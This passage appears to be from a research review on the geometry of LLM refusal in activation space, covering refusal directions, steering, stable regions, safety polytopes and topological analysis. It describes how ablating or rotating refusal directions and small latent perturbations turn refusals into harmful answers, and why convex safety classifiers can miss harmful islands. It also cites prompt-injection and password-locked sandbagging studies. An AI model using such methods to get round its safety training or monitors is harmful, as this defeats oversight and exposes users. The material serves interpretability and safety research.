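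One dimension was enough to control the refusals that come from safety training. Different ways of finding the direction also worked, except that principal component analysis was less successful than the other two methods in Llama. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, which is the difference-in-means vector, before finding directions.

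Wang and colleagues also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything. Even ablating five dimensions wasn't enough to stop these refusals. It had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also did little.

This suggests that the two kinds of refusal work differently, but it doesn't rule out that five dimensions could control general refusal. The researchers ablated only the middle third of the layers, so later layers could still get the instruction to refuse from other tokens. They also computed the general directions at the end of complete replies, where activations may represent the text just written rather than the decision to refuse.

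Steering dimensionality is different from the dimension of R, which equals the dimension of the whole activation space. Steering dimensionality also doesn't determine whether R is connected, as the examples |h₁| > 1 and "h₁ > 1 or h₂ > 1" show.

The chat models in these 2026 studies answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, which gives later tokens more chances to weaken or override an edit to its activations, so a single direction may control the model less reliably.

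### A three-segment path between refusals

Refusal directions suggest a simple way to look for a path between two activations x and y that both cause refusal in the same context. Move both a distance a along r̂ and join the far ends:

x → x + ar̂ → y + ar̂ → y

If the model refuses at every point on all three segments, x and y lie in the same connected piece of R.

This could work even if the boundary is very uneven. Suppose that on every line parallel to r̂, refusal starts at some point and never stops. R is then like the air above a landscape, with r̂ pointing up. R would be connected, because a path between any two points in it could rise above the highest ground between them, cross over, and come down. R would also have no enclosed pockets of compliance, because a path straight down from any compliant activation would never reach R. Jailbreaks would still be possible wherever harmful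 content lay below the boundary.

We can estimate how far out the crossing has to be. Let f(h) be the log-odds of refusal, which is positive inside R. Suppose f rises by at least g for each unit moved along r̂ and changes by at most K for each unit of the crossing. If x and y are a distance D apart, no point on the crossing is more than D/2 from one of its ends. The value of f there is therefore greater than ga − KD/2, so the crossing stays inside R if

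a ≥ KD / (2g)

If f can change as quickly along the crossing as it rises along r̂, then a must be at least half the distance between x and y. In a real model, f may rise in jumps rather than steadily, because later layers can pull nearby activations into the same basin.

We can't simply make a enormous, however. In most modern transformers, normalisation bounds each update, so the updates hardly matter once a is large enough, and the final vector points almost exactly along r̂ regardless of the prompt. The score of token t then approaches

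wₜ·Gr̂ / rms(r̂) + bₜ

in the earlier notation for the output layer with RMS normalisation. If refusal openers have more than half the probability under these scores, any crossing far enough out stays inside R. If they have less than half, every path that goes far enough along r̂ eventually leaves R, at least when we define refusal by its opening tokens. An experimenter can find out by passing r̂ directly through the output layer. A refusal direction from a middle layer affects the reply through later layers, so there is no particular reason to expect refusal openers to win.

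Even if the openers are the most likely way to start the reply, the rest may be nonsense. A useful value of a must be large enough for the crossing to hold despite any dips in f, but small enough for replies to stay coherent.

### What existing experiments show about this path

Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at increasing strengths, and their results are relevant to the two segments parallel to r̂. They used 100 harmful prompts, 50 of which they chose because the unsteered model refused them. The first four numeric columns give the share of all 100 prompts that the steered model refused.

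| Source of direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 | Minimum number of the 50 refused at all four strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 42 |
| Help with crime | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 43 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| Incomplete questions | 94% | 92% | 94% | 98% | 28 |
| Unsupported requests | 89% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 24 |

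The last column is a worst-case bound calculated for this report. It assumes that every failure to refuse was on one of those 50 prompts and that no prompt failed at more than one strength. For the safety direction, there were 8 failures in total, so the model refused at least 42 of the 50 prompts at every strength tested. The model therefore seems to keep refusing in most cases when its activations are pushed along r̂, though it could still comply at strengths between those tested.

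Refusal doesn't always persist as steering gets stronger. In another experiment, Joad and colleagues steered Llama along directions built from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. With the incomplete-question direction, the number of recognised refusals to 100 harmful prompts fell from 97 at strength 1.0 to 77 at strength 1.2. The replies no longer recognised as refusals might have been harmful answers or nonsense.

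At α = 1.5, Marshall and colleagues' edit places activations from different prompts on the same flat sheet, perpendicular to r̂. Llama 3 8B then refused harmful and harmless prompts at similarly high rates. This is some evidence that a path between two refused activations could rise to this sheet and cross within it while the model keeps refusing. However, the prompts sample only separate points on the sheet, each with its own context, so the model could still comply somewhere between them.

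None of these experiments includes the three-segment test. A convincing version would need the same precautions as any path search on activations: y must still cause refusal in x's context, the checked points must be closely spaced, and the replies must remain coherent. Refusal must also persist for each pair of activations, not just on average. Moving a single token's activation must be enough to affect the reply, because moving every token's activation would test the larger space of all the tokens' activations combined.

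If one path fails, the experimenter could try again with other directions from a refusal cone, or with a different distance a.

The most informative pairs would combine different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime and refusing because the model lacks an ability. The directions for these two kinds differ more than the directions for two safety refusals, so comparing them is more likely to reveal a split if there is one.

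## Perturbing activations to find where behaviour changes

Steering experiments mostly push activations in a direction that researchers have already linked to refusal. A more general method is to move an activation step by step along a line or circle, run the rest of the model at each step, and record where the output changes. On ordinary text, the output often stays almost constant at first and then changes abruptly, so activation space seems to contain large regions with sharp edges. The refusal region R could contain one of these regions or many.

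### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts. Let A and B be the activations at the prompts' last tokens after the first layer. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. They then measured d(α), how far the replacement moved the activation that comes out of the last layer.

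When the two prompts called for different next words, d stayed low at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. When the prompts were nearly the same, such as two sentences about an old book that end in "dust" and "mist", d rose almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", while similar ones probably share a region.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. It was almost absent in untrained models and sharpened during training. Either new regions or sharper boundaries could steepen the average curve, so the researchers also mapped flat slices through three activations in OLMo-7B. The boundaries in these slices sharpened during training, and a few slices showed possible signs of regions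 splitting. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Stable regions seem to be much larger than the pieces on which a network's formula stays the same. Qwen2's MLPs contain gates, units that respond differently depending on the sign of their input. The researchers compared the last-layer gates at the two ends of a line and found that hundreds or thousands had switched sign, although the output appeared to jump only once. The true number is higher, because this count covers one layer and misses gates that switch twice.

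The curve of d could show a single jump even if the line crossed two boundaries. This would happen if the line passed through a third region whose output was about as far from the first prompt's output as the second prompt's output is, because d would hardly change between the third region and the last. In three example pairs, the scores of the two prompts' top predictions changed along with d, which makes a hidden region less likely there. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) uses a better measure, the distance from the first output divided by the sum of the distances from both. With this measure, a third region equally far from both outputs would appear as a flat section at one half. The paper's main example, from GPT-2 Large, has a single rapid change.

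### What causes the plateaus

The flat parts of these curves are called activation plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found them by rotating real activations towards random ones. The output of GPT-2 small barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately.

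They had predicted plateaus from a theory about superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Features then interfere with one another, so the network needs some form of error correction to stop the interference from building up.

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus to the MLPs. The plateaus remained when they held every attention output at its average along the path, but disappeared when they did the same to the MLP outputs. Each extra layer between the edit and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their input at the boundaries, and more of their neurons switched on or off there.

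We should expect some stability around real activations even without error correction, because a model that predicts text well has to treat small variations of familiar inputs alike. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledge that their comparison may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unnatural activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that these lacked the plateaus of real ones.

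A plateau around a refused activation wouldn't protect it against every small change. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that minor shifts in activations can cause unsafe responses. A deliberately chosen change can have a much larger effect than a random one of the same size, as is also true for images.

### The shape of a plateau

Perturbations in some directions leave a plateau sooner than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported this for directions towards other real activations, but Heimersheim lost confidence in the result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline.

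Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions with mixtures of the same directions instead. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards one direction, another direction or a blend of the two, and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. Let x and y be the two components of the perturbation at that angle, each divided by the amount needed when moving in that direction alone. The researchers fitted the curve

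xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the curve is part of a circle, and a blend must be as large as either pure direction. If p is greater than 2, the curve bulges outwards, and a blend must be larger. Error correction should produce a bulge, because it should let real features through while suppressing mixtures that resemble noise.

In Gemma 2 9B, directions computed from contrasting sentences, such as "he" and "she" versions, had a median p of 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The contrasting directions also had p above 2 in five other models. The effect is small, though, because at p = 2.3 an equal blend has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction (2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true features would give a higher p, because p fell in a toy model when they rotated its known features slightly.

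They also suggest that plateaus could come from a general learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or that natural activations might lie near a curved surface, with later layers moving slightly perturbed activations back to it.

Every value of p found here describes a convex curve, so these plateaus are convex in the slices measured. This is only modest evidence about their full shape, because each fit covers a quarter of a two-dimensional slice and uses the median over 30 prompts. Even if the plateaus are fully convex, R may not be, because it could consist of many of them.

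### The sphere probe

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, measured directly how layers squeeze and stretch activation space. They start with an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it. With x̂ for x divided by its length, they follow the circle

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

This path starts at x when θ = 0, points along u at 90° and reaches −x at 180°. It keeps the activation's length constant. On a straight line, the length would keep growing. In models that normalise each layer's input, the layer would then add almost the same vector at every point far enough along the line.

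Next, they pass every point on the circle through one or more layers, f, to get a new closed curve:

η(θ) = f(γ(θ))

The speed |dη/dθ| is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Where the speed is low, the layers pack nearby activations more closely together than elsewhere on the circle, and where it is high, they spread them apart. A valley in the speed is a basin, and a peak between two valleys is a barrier. With a second direction, the circle becomes a sphere, and the researchers measure how much the layers stretch each small patch of its surface.

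To look for barriers, they drew circles through pairs of activations from unrelated documents. As controls, they made two kinds of synthetic activation that fall inside a basin as natural ones do:

- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a randomly chosen natural activation, which preserves the mean and variance of every coordinate but breaks the correlations between them.
- Gaussian activations are random draws with the same mean and covariance as natural activations.

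Natural pairs typically had a barrier between them after several layers, while synthetic pairs mostly shared one basin. The researchers then tested 128 new natural pairs. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
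| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

The mean and covariance of natural activations therefore can't explain the barriers. The layers also lengthened natural activations moderately but shortened many synthetic ones. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, they grew at closer to the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

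These pairs came from random positions in random documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. Refusal experiments often involve such activations, because every prompt in a chat template ends with the same marker token.

### The refusal and compliance basins

Finlayson and colleagues also applied the probe to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a refusal direction computed from the difference between average activations. For each token of a reply, they mapped the stretching around its activation, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other.

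When the model answered a harmless question, its activations lay in one basin, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused a harmful request, the positions were reversed. The researchers then repeated the harmless question but moved the activation of the reply's first token to the lowest-speed point on the refusal side. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin.

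This edit fits the definition of R more closely than steering at every token does, because it changes only one token's activation. It identifies one point in R for that token, layer and context. Activations at later tokens add less evidence, since by then the context includes the model's own refusal, which the model would probably represent as a refusal even without the edit.

The basins may also help explain why some brief pushes don't change the output, such as the harmfulness direction added once in the multilingual model described earlier. If a push stops short of a barrier, later layers could pull the activation back. But the two experiments used different models and directions, and nobody has tested this explanation.

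The evidence that basins affect behaviour is stronger for languages than for refusal. Finlayson and colleagues recorded the model's most likely next token along paths from English to Chinese. The model predicted English tokens from activations in the first basin and Chinese tokens from those in the second. They then chose a steering strength for each activation that moved it into the Chinese basin. On a new kind of text, this reduced non-Chinese output to 6.6%, from 8.2% with the best fixed strength. The refusal maps cover only one harmless and one harmful request, and they don't show the output at each point along the way.

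### Why separate basins can belong to one refusal region

Basins depend on how layers squeeze space, while R depends on what the model writes. A simple example shows that the two need not match. Suppose the activation is a single number h and the layers compute

F(h) = h − sin(2πh) / (2π)

The speed is 1 − cos(2πh), which is zero at every whole number and highest halfway between them, so there is a basin around each whole number and a barrier between each pair of neighbours. If the model refuses when F(h) > ½, then R is h > ½, a single connected region that contains infinitely many basins, and the model's behaviour doesn't change at the barriers between them. If it refuses when F(h) > 1 instead, R begins in the middle of a basin, where the speed is zero, so behaviour changes without a barrier.

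Most unrelated natural activations have barriers between them, so the activations of two refused prompts may well have one too. Finding that barrier wouldn't show that R is split.

The maps are also two-dimensional slices of a 4,096-dimensional space, and a connected region can look split in a slice, as the doughnut did. Curved slices are harder to interpret than flat ones, because even a convex region can look split on a sphere. For example, the strip −½ < y < ½ is convex but meets the circle x² + y² = 1 in two separate arcs.

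An unbroken path of refusals within a slice would still show that the path's two ends are connected. The refusal maps can't show such a path between the two refusals because each map has its own context.

### Refusal around a full circle

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) recorded refusals while rotating activations around a circle. They chose a plane that contains the refusal direction and the main direction in which refusal directions vary between layers. They changed only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction, rotating the part in this plane to a chosen angle and keeping the rest unchanged. They tested every 10° on 104 harmful requests.

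All six models had one arc with many refusals and an opposite arc with few refusals and more harmful replies, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. The edges of the refusal arc depend on what counts as refusing. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B refused outright at 20° and gave a harmful answer at 200°, but at 300° it called the request unethical and offered a safe alternative.

If R had the two-piece shape |h₁| > 1 from the earlier example, a large enough circle would have two refusal arcs at opposite ends. Vu and Nguyen's result is evidence against a second piece directly opposite the first, at least within the range of lengths they tested. A second piece could still exist in another plane. They also tried random planes and found little or no effect in five of the six models. However, only about 2% of an activation's length typically lies in a random plane of a 4,096-dimensional space,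 so rotating that part hardly moves the activation.

The refusal arc is also not quite a path inside R. Vu and Nguyen applied this selective rotation before every attention step and MLP, so each angle produces a differently edited network. Their scores are averages over prompts, and a range of compliant angles narrower than 10° could fall between the tested angles.

### Lines between refused prompts

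A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no experiment that builds a path between the activations of two refused prompts and checks for refusal along it. The closest design is Janiak and colleagues' interpolation, which would have to start from two refused prompts and label each reply as a refusal or not.

Their results suggest that if the line from A to B crosses a single sharp boundary, the output might resemble A's on one side and B's on the other. When both ends cause refusal in the same context, the model should then refuse along almost the whole line, and compliance could appear only near the boundary. Such a result would be good evidence that the two refusals are connected, but the prediction extrapolates from ordinary text to refusals.

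The experiment should probably use a middle layer. After only one layer, the template's last token probably holds little information about the request, so the context might determine the reply whatever activation the experimenter inserts. Janiak and colleagues found a smoother but still noticeable jump when they edited the activation after layer 7 of a 28-layer model.

Their 50 steps would also be too coarse to rule out a thin strip of compliance. The experimenter could use the speed measure to find where the output changes fastest and put most of the test points there. A circular path would keep the activation's length natural, which should help avoid nonsensical replies. For paths that use steering, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the greatest strength at which the output doesn't degenerate, for example by becoming almost independent of the prompt.

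If the model complied near the jump, the experimenter could try bending the path around that point, as researchers have done with image classifiers.

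## The shape of sampled harmful and harmless activations

Many studies of refusal run labelled prompts through a model, record one activation for each without altering it, and describe the resulting cloud of points. This shows where the activations of real prompts lie, but not what the model would do at the points in between. The labels usually describe the prompt rather than the model's reply, so these clouds are better evidence about the harmful-content region H than about the refusal region R.

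### Graph convexity

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measure convexity along routes that pass only through sampled points:

1. Join each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, and give each edge a length equal to the distance between its ends.
2. Pick two activations to which the model gives the same label, and find the shortest route between them along the edges.
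3. Score the route by the share of its intermediate points that have that label. Two points that share an edge score 1, and two points with no route between them score 0.
4. Average the scores of many pairs.

A set of points is graph convex if every two of its points have a shortest route that stays in the set.

In a small example, five activations lie at the corners A, B, C, D and E of a regular pentagon, and each is joined to its two nearest neighbours instead of ten, so the edges are the sides of the pentagon. The model refuses at every corner except E. The shortest route from A to D goes through E and scores 0, while the other five pairs of corners where the model refuses score 1. The average is 5/6, even though A, B, C and D form an unbroken chain of refusals.

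Now suppose the model also answers at B. Both of A's neighbours are then answered, so A is cut off from C and D in the graph, and the average falls to 1/3. But R could still be convex, because the triangle ACD contains all three refused corners and neither of the answered ones. The score can also be too high, because C and D score 1 for sharing an edge even if the model would comply at every point between them.

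Tětková and colleagues also compute a second score that tests the space between activations. They place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between two activations, run the rest of the network from each point, and count how many get the same label as the ends. Nobody seems to have run this line test between refused prompts, with refusal as the label and the context held fixed.

They applied both scores to networks for images, speech, text, blood-cell photographs and wrist-sensor recordings. The text network, RoBERTa, sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. If the labels were random, the graph score would be about one divided by the number of classes, or 5% for the posts. The actual scores were well above that in every network, and fine-tuning generally raised them. In the pretrained RoBERTa, the straight-line score rose steeply in the later layers, but the graph score hardly changed.

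The last layer is useful for checking the graph score because each class's region there must be convex, like each token's region at a language model's output layer. The straight-line score is 100%, as expected, but the graph score is lower, in some networks by a lot. For the sensor recordings, Tětková and colleagues suggest that the samples within a class form separate groups. Sampled points can therefore look fragmented even when they lie in a region known to be convex.

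### When planes can separate two sets

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. A single plane can separate two finite sets of activations exactly when their convex hulls don't overlap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove a version that also covers infinite sets. If C is closed and bounded and D is the rest of the data, one plane can separate them if and only if

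Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅

where Conv means the convex hull, and the closure adds any limit points. With several planes, C has to lie on the correct side of all of them, while each point of D only has to be on the wrong side of one. The condition then becomes

Conv(C) ∩ closure(D) = ∅

The second pattern of refusals on the pentagon meets only the weaker condition. The segment from B to E crosses the triangle ACD, so no single line can separate the answered corners from the refused ones. Two lines can separate them, one just outside AC and the other just outside AD.

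A small sample can easily meet these conditions by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, one plane can separate any 4,097 activations in general position, however they are labelled. A plane that separates the training prompts is therefore evidence of a flat boundary only if it also separates new ones.

The hull condition is almost as weak. Suppose activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and a new activation x has the typical length √d. If x lies in the hull of N others, at least one of them must extend at least as far as x in the direction of x. The chance that a given activation does so is less than e^(−d/2), so x is unlikely to lie in the hull unless N is at least about e^(d/2). This is about 22,000 for d = 20 and far too many to sample for d = 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the effective d is probably far below 4,096, but a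 sample of a few thousand prompts may still never violate the condition.

### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, fit a convex shape to safe text. They first turn an activation h into a list of features, f = ReLU(Wh + b), using a learned layer that they call a concept encoder. The safe set is then

{ f : φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K }

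Each inequality defines a half-space, and a shape bounded by flat faces in this way is a polytope. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ together. The loss penalises a safe example for every face that it violates or satisfies by less than a margin κ:

max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ)

An unsafe example only has to violate one face, which the training algorithm assigns to it:

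max(0, κ − φₖ·f + ξₖ)

When the model later produces an activation outside the polytope, an optimiser moves it to a nearby point inside before the model generates the next token.

For each of three models, Chen and colleagues trained a polytope on examples from the three most effective attack methods, then tested it against nine methods. The last two columns compare the polytope's accuracy as a classifier with that of a small neural network (an MLP) with about as many parameters but no convexity requirement.

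| Model | Attack success without polytope | Attack success with polytope | Polytope accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The edits barely changed the models' scores on a broad knowledge test, but they made Ministral's replies incoherent under many attacks, so some of the blocked attacks may have produced nonsense.

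The MLP classified more accurately than the polytope in all three models, so these data are not evidence that the safe region is convex. Chen and colleagues found that the polytope worked better for steering, which they attribute to its geometry. But a polytope can work well for steering even if its boundary doesn't match where the model's behaviour changes.

They also fitted polytopes directly to activations, without the encoder. Attacks on Ministral then succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% with the encoder. These averages cover a different set of attacks from the table. The encoder made little difference in Qwen2. Flat faces seem to suit the learned features much better than Ministral's activation space. Even if a set of features is convex, the set of activations that produces it may not be.

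### The unsafe side

Everything outside the polytope counts as unsafe, so the unsafe set is the union of the half-spaces φₖ·f > ξₖ. Two half-spaces overlap unless their boundaries are parallel and they face in opposite directions. In that case, a third half-space whose boundary is not parallel to theirs overlaps both and connects them. In two or more dimensions, the unsafe set is therefore connected unless the safe set is a slab between two parallel planes. The unsafe set is convex only if a single plane forms the whole boundary.

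In this argument, the features can take any value, but ReLU never produces a negative number. For example, an unsafe set could be the union of the half-spaces f₁ − 2f₂ > 1 and f₂ − 2f₁ > 1. Adding the two inequalities gives f₁ + f₂ < −2, so the half-spaces overlap only where at least one feature is negative. Among the feature values that the encoder can produce, this unsafe set therefore has two separate pieces.

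Mapping the safe and unsafe sets from the encoder's outputs back to activations can change their shape again. Suppose the encoder consists of the two ReLU units from the earlier example, whose outputs a and b add up to |h₁|. The sets a + b ≤ 1 and a + b ≥ 1 are both half-spaces in terms of a and b. If the first is the safe set, the unsafe activations form two pieces, and if the second is the safe set, the safe activations form two pieces.

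The safe set is also convex in activation space if none of the face directions φₖ has a negative entry. Each φₖ·ReLU(Wh + b) is then a convex function of h, so the activations that satisfy each face's inequality form a convex set, and the safe set is the intersection of these sets. In that case, the unsafe set is connected unless the safe set is a slab. Anyone with the trained weights could check the signs of the entries in φₖ.

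### Two planes or two cones per category

Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 faces for the best defence. Uehara, Imai and colleagues argue in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) that far fewer are enough if each kind of harm has its own classifier. They used BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, and replaced the concept encoder with a 16,384-feature sparse autoencoder. For each category, they clustered the unsafe examples, used the cluster centres as the planes' starting directions, and trained the planes and the autoencoder together.

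In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, the method selected two planes for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The remaining category has no reported result. Accuracy was 94.9% for misinformation and between 95.7% and 99.0% for the rest. The older and smaller Qwen2-1.5B used two planes for 10 categories, and its accuracy ranged from 69% to 94% across all 14. In that model, using fewer planes sometimes gave lower accuracy. For child abuse, two planes reached 83.3%, while five planes with random starting directions reached 93.1%.

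The number two may partly reflect how the method chooses the number of clusters. It uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The score isn't defined for a single cluster, so two is probably the smallest number the method could have chosen. The result is good evidence that a category doesn't need many planes, but it doesn't show that a category needs more than one or that the unsafe examples form two natural groups.

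Uehara and colleagues also tried cones in place of half-spaces. Each cone has a tip, an axis and an angle α, and a feature vector counts as unsafe if the line from the tip to it makes an angle of less than α with the axis. At α = 90° the cone is a half-space. Unlike the cones of refusal directions, which contain displacements, these cones contain positions. The learned angle was between 70° and 90° for most categories, but about 50° for child abuse and self-harm.

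The gains in accuracy were small and uneven. The cone raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.4% for child abuse but lowered it from 99.0% to 98.6% for drugs and weapons. One classifier for all the categories reached 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with planes. Uehara and colleagues attribute this gap to the unequal lengths of the planes' directions, which are unrelated to the shape of the unsafe region.

Two narrow cones, unlike two half-spaces, can easily fail to overlap. But if their axes are less than α₁ + α₂ apart, some direction lies inside both cones, and a point that moves far enough in that direction ends up in both. For example, two cones with half-angles of 50° overlap whenever their axes are less than 100° apart. The axes here start out at most 90° apart, because they are averages of features that are never negative. Training may push them further apart, but most of the learned unsafe sets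 are probably connected in feature space. As with the polytope, they may not be connected in activation space.

All the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, and Uehara and colleagues didn't test adversarial prompts. The high accuracy therefore only shows how activations from ordinary harmful text are arranged, and jailbreaks could produce activations in a different region.

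### How much a good convex fit can miss

If a true set C isn't convex, any convex set K makes some errors. Zhang and colleagues define the smallest possible error as

inf ν(C Δ K), over all convex sets K

where C Δ K contains the points that are in one set but not the other, and ν gives the share of the evaluation data in it.

This error can be tiny even if C has pieces that are far apart. Suppose activations lie along a line in this order:

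| Part of the line | Share of activations |
|---|---|
| Harmful island | 3% |
| Harmless | 10% |
| Main harmful part | 47% |
| Harmless | 40% |

A convex set on a line is an interval. If the interval covers both harmful parts, it wrongly includes the 10% between them. If it covers only the main part, it misses the 3% island. The best convex fit is therefore 97% accurate, even though the harmful set is disconnected. An attacker needs to find only one such island, and Uehara and colleagues' accuracies do not rule out islands of this size.

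A fit that has to cover the whole set has a different kind of error, which depends on the distance between the set's pieces. Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CompCPZ* for robots that receive instructions such as "near the red plate or the blue plate". If the pieces of the true set are at least η apart, any covering set with fewer pieces contains a point at least η/2 from the true set. This is because one piece of the covering set must touch two pieces of the true set. If every point in that covering piece were closer than η/2 to the true set, we could divide the points according to which true piece they were near, and the covering piece would not be connected.

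A connected region that covers two distant groups of harmful activations must also include vectors far from both. The same is true of a convex safe set that covers two distant groups of harmless activations. If requests about cooking and programming form such groups, a safety polytope that contains both also contains every point on the line segments between them, including any harmful activations there.

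### Clusters in two-dimensional plots

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, looked for structure by eye in plots of activations. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and reduced the activations to two dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points vary most. The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep close neighbours close, which may bend or tear the cloud of points.

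Hildebrandt and colleagues measured separation as the average distance within a class minus the average distance between the two classes, after rescaling. A score of 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. Each model's best layer scored between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, between −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP. The harmful prompts also split into sub-clusters at layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B, and the harmless prompts did in Bloom.

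Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear and has several dimensions. The scores don't establish that it is nonlinear, because PCA can hide a flat boundary. Suppose activations vary widely in two coordinates, and a small but consistent difference in a third separates harmful from harmless. A plane separates the two groups perfectly, but they look mixed in a two-dimensional PCA projection, which drops the third coordinate. A fair test would compare linear and nonlinear classifiers on new prompts, using all the dimensions.

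Another problem is that Hildebrandt and colleagues labelled prompts harmful or harmless by which of two collections they came from, without using the models' replies. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the two groups best at the first layer, which suggests that differences in wording account for some of the separation.

The sub-clusters show that some groups of prompts have more similar activations than others, possibly because they share topics or sentence patterns. But clusters don't necessarily correspond to connected pieces of R. If R is a half-space, it can contain separate clusters about weapons and fraud with only refusals between them. A single tight cluster can also lie on both sides of a thin region of compliance that contains no sampled prompts.

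Plotting the activations also introduces errors. A PCA plot projects them onto a plane, where two separate regions can overlap. The projection of a connected region is always connected, so a gap in the projection of a whole region would show that the region is disconnected. But a gap in a plot of a finite sample only means that no sampled prompt landed there. In a t-SNE plot, it may not mean even that, because t-SNE can create gaps in a continuous cloud.

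### Persistent homology

Persistent homology measures the cloud in its full space, without relying on a plot. It joins every two points that are closer than a distance ε and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another. As ε increases from zero, separate pieces merge, and loops appear and get filled in. A barcode records the interval of ε over which each piece or loop lasts. Features that last over a wide range of ε are more likely to reflect the shape of the cloud than sampling noise.

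The pentagon has a short barcode. The pentagon's five corners start as separate pieces. When ε passes 1, the sides join them into one piece and create a loop. When ε passes 1.62, the length of a diagonal, every pair of corners is joined and triangles fill the loop.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this method to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared prompts that included ordinary retrieved text with prompts whose retrieved text contained an instruction planted by an attacker. For each layer they studied, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations for each kind of prompt and computed each sample's barcode.

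In the attacked clouds, pieces merged at greater distances, and loops were typically fewer and lasted longer. However, the number of loops followed no clear trend in Llama 3 70B, and one of the two loop measures reversed at the last layer in Phi-3-mini and Mixtral. A classifier that used summaries of the barcodes told the two kinds of sample apart perfectly, but it classified whole clouds of 4,096 prompts, which is much easier than classifying a single prompt. On single activations from Mistral 7B, a simple linear method was at least 99.5% accurate at every layer tested, so an almost flat boundary separated the two kinds of prompt.

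Fay and colleagues also studied models that deliberately performed badly unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Neither comparison is between refusals and answers, but they came closest when they grouped the planted instructions by whether the model carried them out, ignored them or refused them. In the middle layers, the neighbourhoods of instructions the model carried out or ignored spread in more directions than those of ordinary prompts, while the instructions it refused fell in a more compact area.

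The average distance at which points merge mostly measures how spread out they are, so a cloud that merges later isn't necessarily more fragmented. Suppose there are two tight groups of 50 points, with neighbours 1 apart and the groups 10 apart. Of the 99 merges, 98 happen at a distance of 1 and one at 10, for an average of 1.09. A single even cloud with neighbours 1.2 apart has a higher average, 1.2, even though it isn't split. A few merges that come much later than all the others would be evidence of separate groups.

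Even that would describe the prompts rather than the refusal region, since the method doesn't test what the model does between the points. The method also can't reveal pockets here, because Fay and colleagues computed only pieces and loops, and a pocket can exist without creating either.

### Testing the edges

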